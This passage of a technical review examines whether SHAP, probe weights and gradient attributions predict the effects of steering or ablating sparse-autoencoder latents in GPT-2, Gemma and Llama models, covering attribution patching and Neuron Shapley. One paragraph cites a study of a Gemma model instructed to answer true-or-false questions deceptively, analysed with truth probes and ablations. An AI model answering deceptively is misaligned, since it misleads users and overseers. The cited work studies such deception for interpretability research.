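SHAP predicts the size of the effects weakly and doesn't predict their direction. Its correlation of 0.256 with effect size accounts for about 7% of the variation in ranks, and with 116 latents the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.42. The linear probe's raw weights predict direction moderately well but size hardly at all. It makes sense that they predict direction, because steering a latent upwards changes the probe's score by the latent's weight times the amount added, so the sign of the weight gives the direction of that change.

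Which score is more faithful therefore depends on the criterion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argues that the choice of criterion needs its own justification. A researcher looking for latents to study mainly needs to know the size of each latent's effect, while one who wants to make a model's text more positive also needs to know its sign.

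Xie and Al-Moubayed count four significant results out of eight for the linear probe, but SHAP and the two gradient methods are identical there, so three of the four are the same number. That leaves two separate findings, one for SHAP and one for the weights. Counting the SHAP result only once doesn't weaken it, since the corrected p-value is about 0.011 either way.

Part of SHAP's correlation with effect size may come from the scale of the activations. The steering amount was proportional to a latent's average value when active, so latents with large activations were steered more. SHAP scores also grow with the spread of a latent's activations, whereas raw weights don't. A ranking by activation size alone would show how much of the 0.256 correlation comes from scale, but the paper doesn't include one. It does repeat the test with equal steering amounts, but on only 20 latents, which is too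 few to settle this.

Results varied widely across samples of 20 latents. In the first random draw, SHAP's correlation with effect size was −0.083 for the linear probe and −0.298 for the neural probe. Over ten draws, the averages were 0.264 and 0.189, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.25. None of the 150 tests in this series was significant after correction, which Xie and Al-Moubayed take as a sign that the findings depend on which latents are sampled. But a correlation over 20 latents has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even without correction, and about 0.7 to pass the strictest threshold of a correction over 80 tests. Tests this small would usually miss a true correlation of 0.26, so they are weak evidence against the result for all 116 latents. The ten draws don't replicate that result either, because they all came from the same 116.

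### A signed average that mostly cancels

It is odd that SHAP should fail on direction where the weights succeed, since SHAP on a linear probe is computed from the weights. The likely reason is the way Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP values. Instead of the usual mean absolute value, which is also the default in SHAP's *bar plot*, they used the mean signed value in order to keep the direction. For latent j in a linear probe, this is

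Φ_j = w_j · (mean of latent j over the evaluation texts − mean of latent j over the background texts).

The evaluation sample has 2,000 texts and the background has 100. Both come from the same randomly divided dataset, so the expected difference between their means is zero. The observed difference is mostly sampling noise, typically about √(1/100 + 1/2000) ≈ 0.10 standard deviations of the latent. A latent with a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 would typically score about 0.1 above or below zero. With infinitely large samples, every latent would score zero, whatever its weight.

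The sign of Φ_j is therefore the sign of the weight multiplied by a nearly random sign. If the weights predict direction with a correlation of 0.410, random sign changes should reduce the correlation to about zero, which fits the observed −0.054. About 95% of the noise variance comes from the small background sample. If the sample means are roughly normally distributed, drawing another 100 background texts would reverse about 48% of the signs.

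The neural probe has the same problem. SHAP compares each text with every background text and averages the results. Swapping the two texts reverses the sign of every latent's share. When both texts come from the same pool, either order is equally likely, so the shares average to zero for any probe. The approximation that Xie and Al-Moubayed used for the neural probe has this symmetry too. Their gradient methods use the background mean as a single baseline, so the shares from those methods cancel only partially.

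Noise affects the ranking by importance less, because it cannot change the sign of an absolute value. Each score is the usual weight times spread, multiplied by a random factor. Under the same normal approximation, the scores of two latents with equal weights and spreads would differ by a factor of three or more 41% of the time. The correlations of 0.256 and 0.279 may therefore understate how well an ordinary SHAP ranking predicts effect size.

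The paper doesn't test mean absolute SHAP, so this explanation is a prediction. It would be easy to check for the linear probe, because the effects of the interventions are already measured and the new score can be computed from the weights and the table of activations. Mean absolute SHAP has no sign, but a researcher could take the sign from the latent's weight in the linear probe, or from the slope of its local SHAP values against its activation in the neural probe.

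A small background is much less of a problem when the ranking uses absolute values. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on intensive-care records and ranked its input variables by summed absolute SHAP values. They repeated the ranking with 100 random backgrounds of each size. With 100 rows per background, the top quarters of two rankings overlapped by 0.90 on average (shared variables divided by all variables in either). The exact order was less stable, especially in the middle of the ranking, but became more stable with larger backgrounds.

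Even a corrected score may be a poor predictor of what an intervention will do. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to patterns in the input from latents that have an understandable effect on the output, and find that few latents do both. Steering became two to three times as effective when they removed latents with little effect on the output. A probe trained on text labels favours latents that respond to the input. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering.

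### Agreement among attribution methods

The three attribution methods largely agreed about which latents were important on the neural probe, where agreement is not guaranteed. The rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient × input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient × input. The methods' correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement among methods is not evidence that they identify causally important latents.

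Some of the agreement may even come from noise, because all three methods used the same 100 background texts and the same evaluation texts. If a latent happened to be more active in one sample than in the other, all three would tend to score it highly.

Agreement also depends on how similar the methods' formulas are. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared rankings of input words in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the same sentiment task. Integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.50 with a version of SHAP built on integrated gradients, but only 0.05 with DeepLIFT, which compares activations with reference values. DeepLIFT had a correlation of 0.45 with a version of SHAP built on it. Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop judging an explanation by its agreement with other methods, because no method is established as the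 standard.

The SHAP version that Xie and Al-Moubayed used for their neural probe is the one built on DeepLIFT, yet it agreed fairly well with integrated gradients. The probe may simply be close to linear, since it has only one small hidden layer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that several methods, including DeepLIFT with a zero baseline and gradient × input, give identical results on linear models. (Neely and colleagues also used Kendall's correlation, which usually gives lower values than the Spearman correlation in the GPT-2 experiment.)

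Similar directions can also have very different causal effects. Tigges and colleagues used five methods to find a sentiment direction, and in the first layer of GPT-2 Small the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. They tested the same methods in Pythia-1.4B by swapping the sentiment component between positive and negative film reviews. The direction found by training on the model's output reversed the model's preference in 53.5% of cases. The directions found from activations alone, including the weights of a logistic probe, reversed it in 12% to 17%.

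### Scores for single texts

A global score could fail because averaging hides differences between texts. To test this, Xie and Al-Moubayed selected two groups of latents for each of 100 texts: the 20 with the largest SHAP values on that text and the 20 with the largest global scores. They ablated each latent separately and, within each text, correlated the effects with the local scores and with the global scores. The table gives the averages over the 100 texts.

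| Probe | Latents compared | Effect size, local score | Effect size, global score | Signed effect, local score | Signed effect, global score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear | Active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural | All | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Neural | Active only | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

When all latents were included, local scores predicted effect size far better than global scores overall, and they did better on each of the 100 texts. But most latents with high global scores are inactive in any given text, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. Local scores had an advantage because they reflect which latents are active, while global scores rank many inactive ones high. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore repeated the comparison with active latents only. The local advantage disappeared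 for the linear probe, and global scores were significantly better for the neural probe.

Local SHAP still captures more than how active a latent is. When Xie and Al-Moubayed controlled for the strength of each latent's activation, local SHAP's correlation with effect size was 0.184 for the linear probe and 0.150 for the neural probe. They did not do the same calculation for the global score.

The control counts a latent as "active" only if it is active at the last token, but the ablation applied to every token. A latent that is inactive at the last token can be active earlier in the text, and ablating it there can change the output. The control leaves out these latents because it compares only active ones.

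The local advantage for direction remained after the control, at 0.455 for the linear probe and 0.532 for the neural one. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that local scores carry directional information that averaging destroys. The cancellation described above offers a simpler explanation, at least for the linear probe. When a latent's activation is above its background mean, as it usually is when the latent is active, its local SHAP value has the same sign as its weight. The local score may therefore only recover the sign of the weight, which the signed average does not reliably preserve. Adding the raw weight to this comparison would show whether local SHAP contributes anything beyond it.

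Random signs would give the global score a correlation near zero on average, so they don't fully explain −0.311 and −0.438. These values could come from a single unlucky draw. All 100 texts share one set of global scores, and both probes use the same background, so the same chance errors would appear in every row of the table. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹⁷, don't rule this out because they treat the texts as independent. The cause could also be systematic, and repeating the comparison with several backgrounds would distinguish the two.

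### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Weak correlations on ordinary text could mean that the scores are poor or that the experiment cannot detect good ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed checked this with 100 pairs of texts that differ by a known edit. For deletions, they took texts with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and removed that word. For insertions, they took texts with no such word and appended "it was", a sentiment word and a full stop.

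GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions. This is better than chance, but the measure still missed or reversed roughly a quarter of these obvious changes. Xie and Al-Moubayed then used AUROC (where chance is 0.5) to test whether each score could distinguish latents whose activation had changed with the edit from randomly chosen latents. They also ablated the latents in the edited text and correlated the scores with each latent's share of the edit's effect.

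| Score | Changed latents, deletion (AUROC) | Changed latents, insertion (AUROC) | Ablation effect, deletion (correlation) | Ablation effect, insertion (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local SHAP | 0.520 | 0.792 | 0.254 | 0.536 |
| Global SHAP | 0.509 | 0.792 | 0.163 | 0.458 |
| Probe weight | 0.503 | 0.610 | −0.099 | 0.167 |

The insertion results show that the experiment can detect a fairly strong relation between scores and effects. For deletions, the scores were hardly better than chance at finding the changed latents. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents, and conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence.

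The design of the edits could produce much of this difference. SHAP scores the text after the edit, when the latents that responded to a deleted word may already be inactive, leaving little effect to measure. Scoring the text before the deletion would be a fairer test.

The position of the edit also matters. An inserted clause comes at the end, so the last token, the only one the probes use, becomes a full stop right after a sentiment word. A deleted word can be anywhere in the text, and its removal may barely affect the last token. Besides sentiment latents, latents for full stops or short closing sentences will respond to the insertion. Global SHAP, which gives a latent the same score on every text, did exactly as well as local SHAP at finding the changed latents. This suggests the added clause activates much the same latents each time. Appending a neutral clause, such as "it was long.",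 would show how many of these latents respond to sentiment.

### One token and two words

Reading only the last token could also weaken the main correlations. Tigges and colleagues found that models collect information about sentiment at neutral tokens, such as commas, full stops and names. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, removing the sentiment direction at every token reduced a model's above-chance accuracy by 76%, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 36%. A table built from last tokens omits information stored at earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues also found GPT-2 latents that never fired at the final position but had a sizeable predicted effect on the output.

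Xie and Al-Moubayed partly addressed this by steering at only the last token, so that the intervention matched the probe's input. When they steered at every token instead, SHAP's correlation with effect size fell from 0.256 to 0.241 for the linear probe and from 0.279 to 0.210 for the neural probe, where it was no longer significant. These differences are small for a sample of 116 latents, so the token mismatch probably explains only a little of the weak result.

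Measuring only at the last token also limits another of their checks. They found almost no correlation (0.063 on average) between the activations of the top 20 latents and the presence of a listed sentiment word, and concluded that these latents are not simple word detectors. But a latent that detects "awful" would normally fire at that word, so a measurement at the last token would miss it unless the text ended there. They have stronger evidence from a classifier that used only the listed words. It was 62.9% accurate, 13 points below the SAE probe, so the latents carry information that the word list lacks.

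These results come from one task, one layer and one SAE in a model with 124 million parameters. The outcome measure is also narrow, because it depends on two words that may be unlikely to follow the text. Neither "wonderful" nor "awful" is a natural next word after a fragment such as "hide new secretions from the parental units", and a latent may shift the balance between them for reasons unrelated to sentiment. In one test on the same corpus, Tigges and colleagues added "Overall the movie was very" to each text before comparing "good" with "bad", so that an opinion would follow naturally. Using such a prompt with several pairs of opposite adjectives would measure each latent's effect more reliably.

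## Factual recall in three model families: why association does not fix an intervention's effect

Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". Guo and colleagues used many prompts about countries and languages to rank the model's SAE latents by their association with the probability of the correct answer. When they set the top-ranked latent to zero, the probability of "Turkish" rose only to 0.353. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much.

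The example illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is. Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required latents chosen with gradients to have larger effects than the top-ranked ones. Only one combination of model and task met this rule. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, the second latent again had the larger effect, but it raised the probability by only 0.014 and 0.007. The paper's stronger evidence is a proof that rankings based on association do not in general determine an intervention's effect, along with tests on four models and eleven tasks.

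Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Five tasks tested factual recall (capitals in two formats, languages, birthplaces and occupations). The others covered antonyms, last letters of words, patterns within the prompt and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 to test them. The label was the model's own log-probability for the correct answer, which favours association methods because it comes from the same output that the interventions change.

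The ranking method, FDFI, is designed for correlated variables. It converts the latents into uncorrelated coordinates, measures how much each coordinate helps to predict the label, and divides that importance among the original latents. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction then selects latents at a false discovery rate of 5%. It selected 39 latents for the language task in Gemma-2-9B.

### Two predictions of an intervention's effect

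A ranking score such as an FDFI statistic isn't measured in units of effect, so it can't predict how far an intervention will move the output. Guo and colleagues therefore compared two quantities that can. Let H be a layer's activations, F(H) the output that the later layers compute from them, and Δ(H) the edit that an intervention adds to H. Steering adds the same edit on every prompt, whereas zero-ablation subtracts the latent's contribution, which is large on some prompts and zero where the latent is inactive.

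The **probe-implied change** comes from the activation table. A linear probe predicts the output from the latent's score, which here means the activation's component along the latent's direction at the last token. The probe-implied change is the probe's slope times the average change in this score under the edit. If the slope is 0.5 and steering adds 2 to the score, the probe-implied change is 1.

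The **intervention attribution** comes from the language model:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each number in H changes while the others stay the same. Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the edit to the corresponding number in H, then summing the products, gives the first-order effect on one prompt. The attribution is the average of this effect over prompts. This gradient passes through the language model's later layers, whereas the gradients in the GPT-2 sentiment experiment came from the probe.

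The calculation is a form of attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching that Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching* in 2023. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one activation with its value from a second prompt, and measures the change in the output. The two prompts might differ only in whether John or Mary gave away the bag. Each replacement needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching instead multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, so two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every unit. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster for every attention head and token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the change that steering or ablation makes to the activation, rather than by the difference between two prompts.

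### Why the table does not determine the effect

Suppose a researcher records two units, and unit 2 equals 5 on every prompt. One model outputs unit 1, and another outputs unit 1 + 10 · (unit 2 − 5). Their outputs match on every recorded prompt, so they produce the same table. But raising unit 2 by 1 leaves the first model's output unchanged and raises the second model's by 10.

This can happen even when both units vary. If units 1 and 2 are always equal, the table is the same whether the output depends on unit 1 or unit 2. Steering only one of them would make them unequal, which none of the prompts does.

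The general proof uses the same construction. Let x_1 to x_n be the observed activations, and let v be a direction perpendicular to every difference between them. Define a second model by

G(x) = F(x) + t · v · (x − x_1).

The added term is zero at every observed activation, so F and G agree there, but steering by ε along v changes G by εt more than it changes F. Since t can be any positive or negative number, the table is compatible with any effect. The same is true of an edit that lies only partly along v. The argument fails only if the average edit is an exact linear combination of differences between observed activations. A set of n prompts gives at most n − 1 independent differences, while a single token's activation in these four models has between 768 and 4,096 numbers.

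Any score computed from the table alone must be the same for F and G, so a better statistical method applied to that table cannot tell them apart. Boruta would train the same forests and confirm the same units, given the same random seeds. SHAP would explain the same probe and return the same values, even in its "interventional" version, which reruns only the probe. Correlations, class averages and knockoff statistics would also be identical.

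The gradient does differ between the two models, because G's gradient is F's plus t · v. A backward pass differentiates the model's later layers, so it measures the slope in every direction, including those in which the activations never varied across the prompts. Running the intervention also distinguishes F from G, because it tests how the model responds to activations that ordinary prompts did not produce.

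An earlier paper, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020), used a similar construction to argue against gradients. It proves that for any classifier one can build another that behaves identically on the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. Gradients depend on the classifier's behaviour away from the data, which is a defect if the aim is to explain decisions on ordinary inputs. But an intervention moves the activations away from their ordinary values, so a researcher needs this dependence to predict the intervention's effect.

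The problem is worse when people supply the labels, such as the sentiment of a review, because the table then contains nothing that the later layers computed. Two models with the same early layers but different later layers would produce the same table, however many reviews it contained.

### Curvature, omitted variables and uneven edits

Once the gradients are available, Guo and colleagues can calculate why the probe and the attribution disagree. For any linear probe, the gap is exactly

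probe-implied change − attribution = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance of edit and gradient.

The curvature term arises because a probe fits a straight line across prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. Suppose a unit's activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output is the activation cubed. The line through the two points has slope 1, but the cube's slope is 3 at both. If steering adds 1 to the activation, the probe implies that the output changes by 1, while the attribution is 3. The term disappears if the output is linear in the activations or if the activations are normally distributed, but SAE latents are not normally distributed.

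The omitted-variable term arises because correlated units move together in ordinary text, whereas steering can move one of them alone. For example, suppose two units each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the output equals unit 2. A probe fitted only on unit 1 has a slope of 0.9, which is the covariance of unit 1 with the output divided by the variance of unit 1. That slope implies that steering unit 1 up by 1 will raise the output by 0.9, but the true effect is 0 because the output depends only on unit 2.

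In the decomposition, the edit is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1), so the attribution is 1·0 + 0·1 = 0. On ordinary prompts where unit 1 is higher by 1, unit 2 is higher by 0.9 on average, so the change the probe has learned from is (1, 0.9). The omitted-variable term is the effect of the difference between these two changes:

[(1, 0.9) − (1, 0)] · (0, 1) = 0.9.

The curvature term is zero because the output is linear, and the covariance is zero because the edit is the same on every prompt. The omitted-variable term is therefore the whole gap.

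A probe trained on both units would find the correct weights, 0 and 1. It would also give a high weight to a suppressor variable, which is correct here if the model's output depends on that variable. If the correlation were exactly 1, this second probe would fail too, because the units would never differ and any split of the weight between them would fit the table equally well.

The third term matters for ablation. Suppose a unit is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is the unit's square divided by 4. Zero-ablation changes the unit by 0 or −2, an average of −1. The output's slope is 0 when the unit is 0 and 1 when the unit is 2, an average of 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives −0.5, which is also the probe-implied change. But the attribution is the average of 0·0 and −2·1, or −1, because ablation changes the unit only on the prompts where the output is sensitive to it.

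Here the probe correctly predicts the effect of the real ablation, and the attribution is wrong. Setting the unit to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average change of −0.5. The slope at 2 overstates the effect because the curve flattens on the way down to 0. A gap between the two predictions therefore does not necessarily mean the probe is wrong, and only running the intervention can show which is closer.

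### Measured effects in the four models

Guo and colleagues compared test prompts only with others that had the same task, correct answer and length in tokens. Otherwise, differences between answers and lengths would have made up 63–82% of the typical probe coefficient. They then compared both predictions with real interventions. In the table, the size ratio is for steering the latents that FDFI selected, and is the median attribution divided by the probe-implied change, ignoring signs. The other columns are for zero-ablating one latent at a time. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

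| Model | Size ratio | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe typically overstated the first-order effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 35. Small groups of prompts make probe coefficients noisy, and noise alone can make them too large, so Guo and colleagues simulated the results they would expect if the true coefficients equalled the attributions. The simulated median ratio of attribution to coefficient was between 7% and 23%, and all 20,000 simulated medians were above the observed value in every model. The evidence is weaker for individual latents, because the gap was statistically significant for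 only 227 of 756 combinations of latent and task.

The curvature term and the omitted-variable term were each typically at least about half the size of the probe coefficient. A large omitted-variable term is to be expected, given how strongly the scores are correlated. Guo and colleagues estimate that the rest of the activation predicts about 99% of the variation in a typical selected latent's score, compared with 81% in the two-unit example.

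The gap was even larger for latents chosen by the size of their probe coefficients. Steering these by a quarter of a standard deviation had an effect 130 to 400 times smaller than the coefficient implied, and in 21–50% of cases the coefficient and the attribution had opposite signs. In all 380 cases, the attribution had the right sign and was closer than the coefficient to the real effect. This is only weak evidence that gradients are useful, because the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent, and a correctly computed derivative must match the effect of a small enough step.

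Ablation is a harder test, because the researcher doesn't choose the size of the edit. The gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, against 17–35% for the probe. The probe's score can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive there. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable attribution but a zero or negligible probe-implied change, almost always because they never fired at the last token.

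Guo and colleagues also tried a fairer probe, which averaged each latent over all the tokens in the prompt. The share of latents for which the edit had no effect on the probe's output fell to 2% or less. The changes implied by these probes were still typically 3 to 18 times as large as the attribution, and had the opposite sign to it in 16–54% of cases. Using only one token therefore explains much of the low sign agreement, but not the exaggerated size of the changes.

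In the Gemma models, the gradient predicted the direction of an ablation's effect better than its exact size. Its correlation with the measured effects within a task averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.57 in Gemma-2-9B. The probe's correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.42.

### Choosing sets of latents

A probe could exaggerate every effect and still rank the latents correctly. Guo and colleagues tested the choice of latents directly. They used each of six methods to select up to ten latents per task, ablated each set on prompts not used in the selection, and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability. The gradient-based method chose the set with the largest predicted total effect. The table shows how much larger that set's measured effect was, in standard deviations, with a 95% interval that allows for variation between tasks.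 The last column counts combinations of model and task.

| Compared with | Average advantage | 95% interval | Gradient set had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 0.37 to 2.30 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.29 to 2.15 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 0.28 to 2.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in class averages | 0.72 | 0.06 to 1.80 | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | −0.18 to 1.44 | 23 of 28 |

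The first three results are clear. Sets chosen by probe coefficient had almost no effect. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, their effect was 0.03, compared with 2.17 for the gradient sets. This was partly because many of their latents were rarely active, which left little to ablate. But the gradient sets also had larger effects per unit of edit than the correlation, rank-test and coefficient sets in every model.

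The advantage over class averages would not be statistically significant after correcting for the five comparisons, and the interval for FDFI includes zero. In Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had the larger average effect. A careful association method may therefore find latents with effects nearly as large as those found using gradients.

The design also favours gradients because maximising the total predicted effect selects latents that all push the answer in the same direction. The correlation method ranks latents by absolute correlation, so its sets can contain latents whose opposite effects cancel when they are ablated together. Choosing only positively or only negatively correlated latents would show how much of the gradient method's advantage comes from this difference. The experiment also doesn't measure what else the ablation changes, so a larger effect is not necessarily better.

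### How far the impossibility result reaches

The proof assumes that if F is a possible model, then F plus any linear function is possible too. No language model satisfies this literally, because a log-probability can't exceed zero, while a linear function grows without limit. This is a minor problem, because adding a small, steep wave along v that equals zero at the observed activations would change the slopes there just as much while keeping the output within a narrow range. A known limit on the model's slopes would narrow the range of possible effects, but usually not to a single value. Knowing what training tends to produce might narrow it further, since Guo and colleagues don't characterise the functions that trained transformers compute.

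The number of prompts matters more. Each group in the evaluation had at most eleven prompts, so its activations varied in at most ten directions. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside those directions. Almost any edit would lie mostly outside ten directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the experiment easily meets the proof's condition. This doesn't show that larger datasets would also meet it.

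If the activations varied freely in every direction, the proof would no longer apply. With unlimited data and the model's own output as the label, a flexible enough method could then recover the slopes from the outputs alone. Ordinary rankings do not attempt this. More data would make a correlation or a one-unit probe more precise, but the probe in the two-unit example would still imply 0.9 after a billion prompts. For large datasets, the decomposition and the measured effects are therefore better reasons than the impossibility result to distrust association.

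The measurements cover one layer per model, about halfway through the network. Arad and colleagues found that latents in the first half of Gemma 2's layers mostly reflect the tokens that activate them, while those in the last third mostly promote particular output tokens. Latents in the middle did little of either. The gap between association and effect could therefore be smaller in late layers.

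### Large edits and the limits of gradients

A gradient describes the model's response to a small change, but steering often uses large ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by steering each latent by one and five times its highest observed activation. At the lower strength, the attribution had the correct sign for 95–98% of the FDFI-selected latents, and its error exceeded half the attribution's size for 4–24%. At the higher strength, the error was that large for 65–74%. At both strengths, the attribution was still closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was for at least 95% of latents.

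Its advantage in ranking shrank faster. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they checked whether each score ranked the latent with the largest steering response first. Random choice would succeed in about three of the 28.

| Steering displacement | Attribution | Probe coefficient | FDFI statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| One maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
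| Five maximum activations | 5 | 3 | 2 |

At the largest displacement, the attribution picked the strongest latent barely more often than chance. The attributions and the measured responses came from the same prompts, so these counts may also somewhat overstate its accuracy at smaller displacements.

Ablating several latents together can cause the same problem. On the prompt about Italy, ablating either of two sets of ten latents should have raised the probability of "Italian", according to the summed gradient predictions. Instead, the probability fell from 0.622 to 0.562 with one set ablated and to 0.593 with the other. The predictions for one latent from each set were nearly correct on the same prompt, so the error came from the larger edit or from interactions between latents.

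Nanda expected attribution patching to work for small parts of the model, such as the output of one head, and to fail for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports results consistent with this, with median errors of 4–7% for attention heads and 42–45% for the residual stream. Estimates for single SAE latents closely tracked the true patching effects, with a correlation of at least 0.9996 for about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2. That test used only one task, in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object.

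A low median error can hide large errors in the components that matter most. On factual prompts, Zhang and Wang found that the average error for the five components with the largest true effects in each model was 42–69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated names had the seventh-largest effect of 144 heads, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

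Attention is one source of such misses. *AtP* (2024) explains that when a head's attention to a token is already close to 0 or 1, a small change in its inputs has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a larger change could redirect the head's attention. Gradient-based estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimates for connections between components with exact patching and found only a weak fit (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the true effects.

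Zhang and Wang reduce the error by adding a second-order term, ½ · Δ · (∇²F)Δ, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the edit. Computing this term takes one more backward pass. In the earlier ablation example, the first-order effect on an active prompt is −2 and the second-order term is +1, which add up to the true change of −1. For the GPT-2 latents, the correction reduced the average error by 81–86%. It can overshoot when the edit is very large, so they also divide the edit into smaller steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

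Another approach is to run a few exact interventions and use the errors they reveal to correct the other estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that attribution patching's errors for a given component tend to go in the same direction on different prompts of one task. Adding each component's average error from a few measured prompts reduced the error in its estimated average effect on factual completion by 75–79%, without any exact measurement on the prompts under study. The paper tested attention heads and neurons, not SAE latents. The same correction could be worth trying on latents, because an intervention attribution is also an average over prompts.

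### What association scores still find

Association is a weak guide to an intervention's effect, but it is usually much better than choosing latents at random. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 latents once by how closely each latent's direction matched a truth probe, and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents, but random lists would share fewer than one on average.

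Ablating 16 of the latents that appeared on both lists reversed 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 reversed 27%. Latents that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and random latents 1%. The difference between shared and probe-only latents was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on one half of the data and ablated them on the other. Shared latents then reversed 12.2% of answers, probe-only latents 8.5% and random ones 1.0%.

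The probe ranking also ignored how active each latent was, which can be measured without gradients. It used only the angle between a latent and the probe, so a latent could rank high even if it was almost never active. Tiwari and colleagues also ablated 16 latents selected by their contributions to the probe's output, which combine direction and activation. This reversed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 latents best aligned with the probe. SHAP on a linear probe combines weight and activation in a similar way, so this result is a reason to prefer SHAP to raw probe weights for finding candidates, though not for predicting the effect of editing them.

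Computing a gradient also requires choosing a specific output to differentiate. The choice is easy for the capital of a country, but a property such as truthfulness or topic can affect thousands of possible next words, and the attribution will depend on which ones the researcher picks. An association score requires only labelled texts. Association with the label is the relevant property for a hallucination detector that reads attention heads without changing them.

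## Ranking units by intervening on the model

Researchers can also use interventions to build the ranking itself, instead of ranking units by association and testing the list afterwards. The simplest way is to ablate one unit at a time and rank the units by how much damage each ablation does. This fails when units duplicate each other. In the earlier example of two nodes that both copy the input, the network works with either node alone, so both would score zero even though the network needs one of them.

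### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) handled this problem in *Neuron Shapley* with the same formula that SHAP uses. The players are neurons instead of columns in a table, and the payoff V(S) is the network's performance when only the neurons in S work normally. Every other neuron outputs its average over a set of validation images. In the two-node example, whichever node joins first raises the payoff from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each node has a Shapley value of 0.5.

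The score is causal because each performance value behind it comes from running the altered network. A neuron whose removal never changes the output gets exactly zero, whereas SHAP can give it a large share if a probe uses it. However, the score depends on the performance measure and on the value that replaces a removed neuron's activation. It also averages over networks with many neurons removed, so it mixes a neuron's role in the intact network with its role in damaged ones.

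Ghorbani and Zou studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. They counted each filter, which detects one pattern anywhere in an image, as one neuron. Their algorithm estimates the values as follows.

1. Start with the full network, remove the filters one at a time in random order, and record the drop in performance at each step.
2. Stop when performance falls below a threshold, and count the remaining filters as zero for this order. A network that barely works has little left to lose.
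3. Repeat with new orders and average each filter's drops. Keep sampling only those filters whose confidence intervals leave it unclear whether they belong in the top 100.

In SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, step 3 reduced the number of samples from about 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters. Early stopping reduced it roughly another tenfold.

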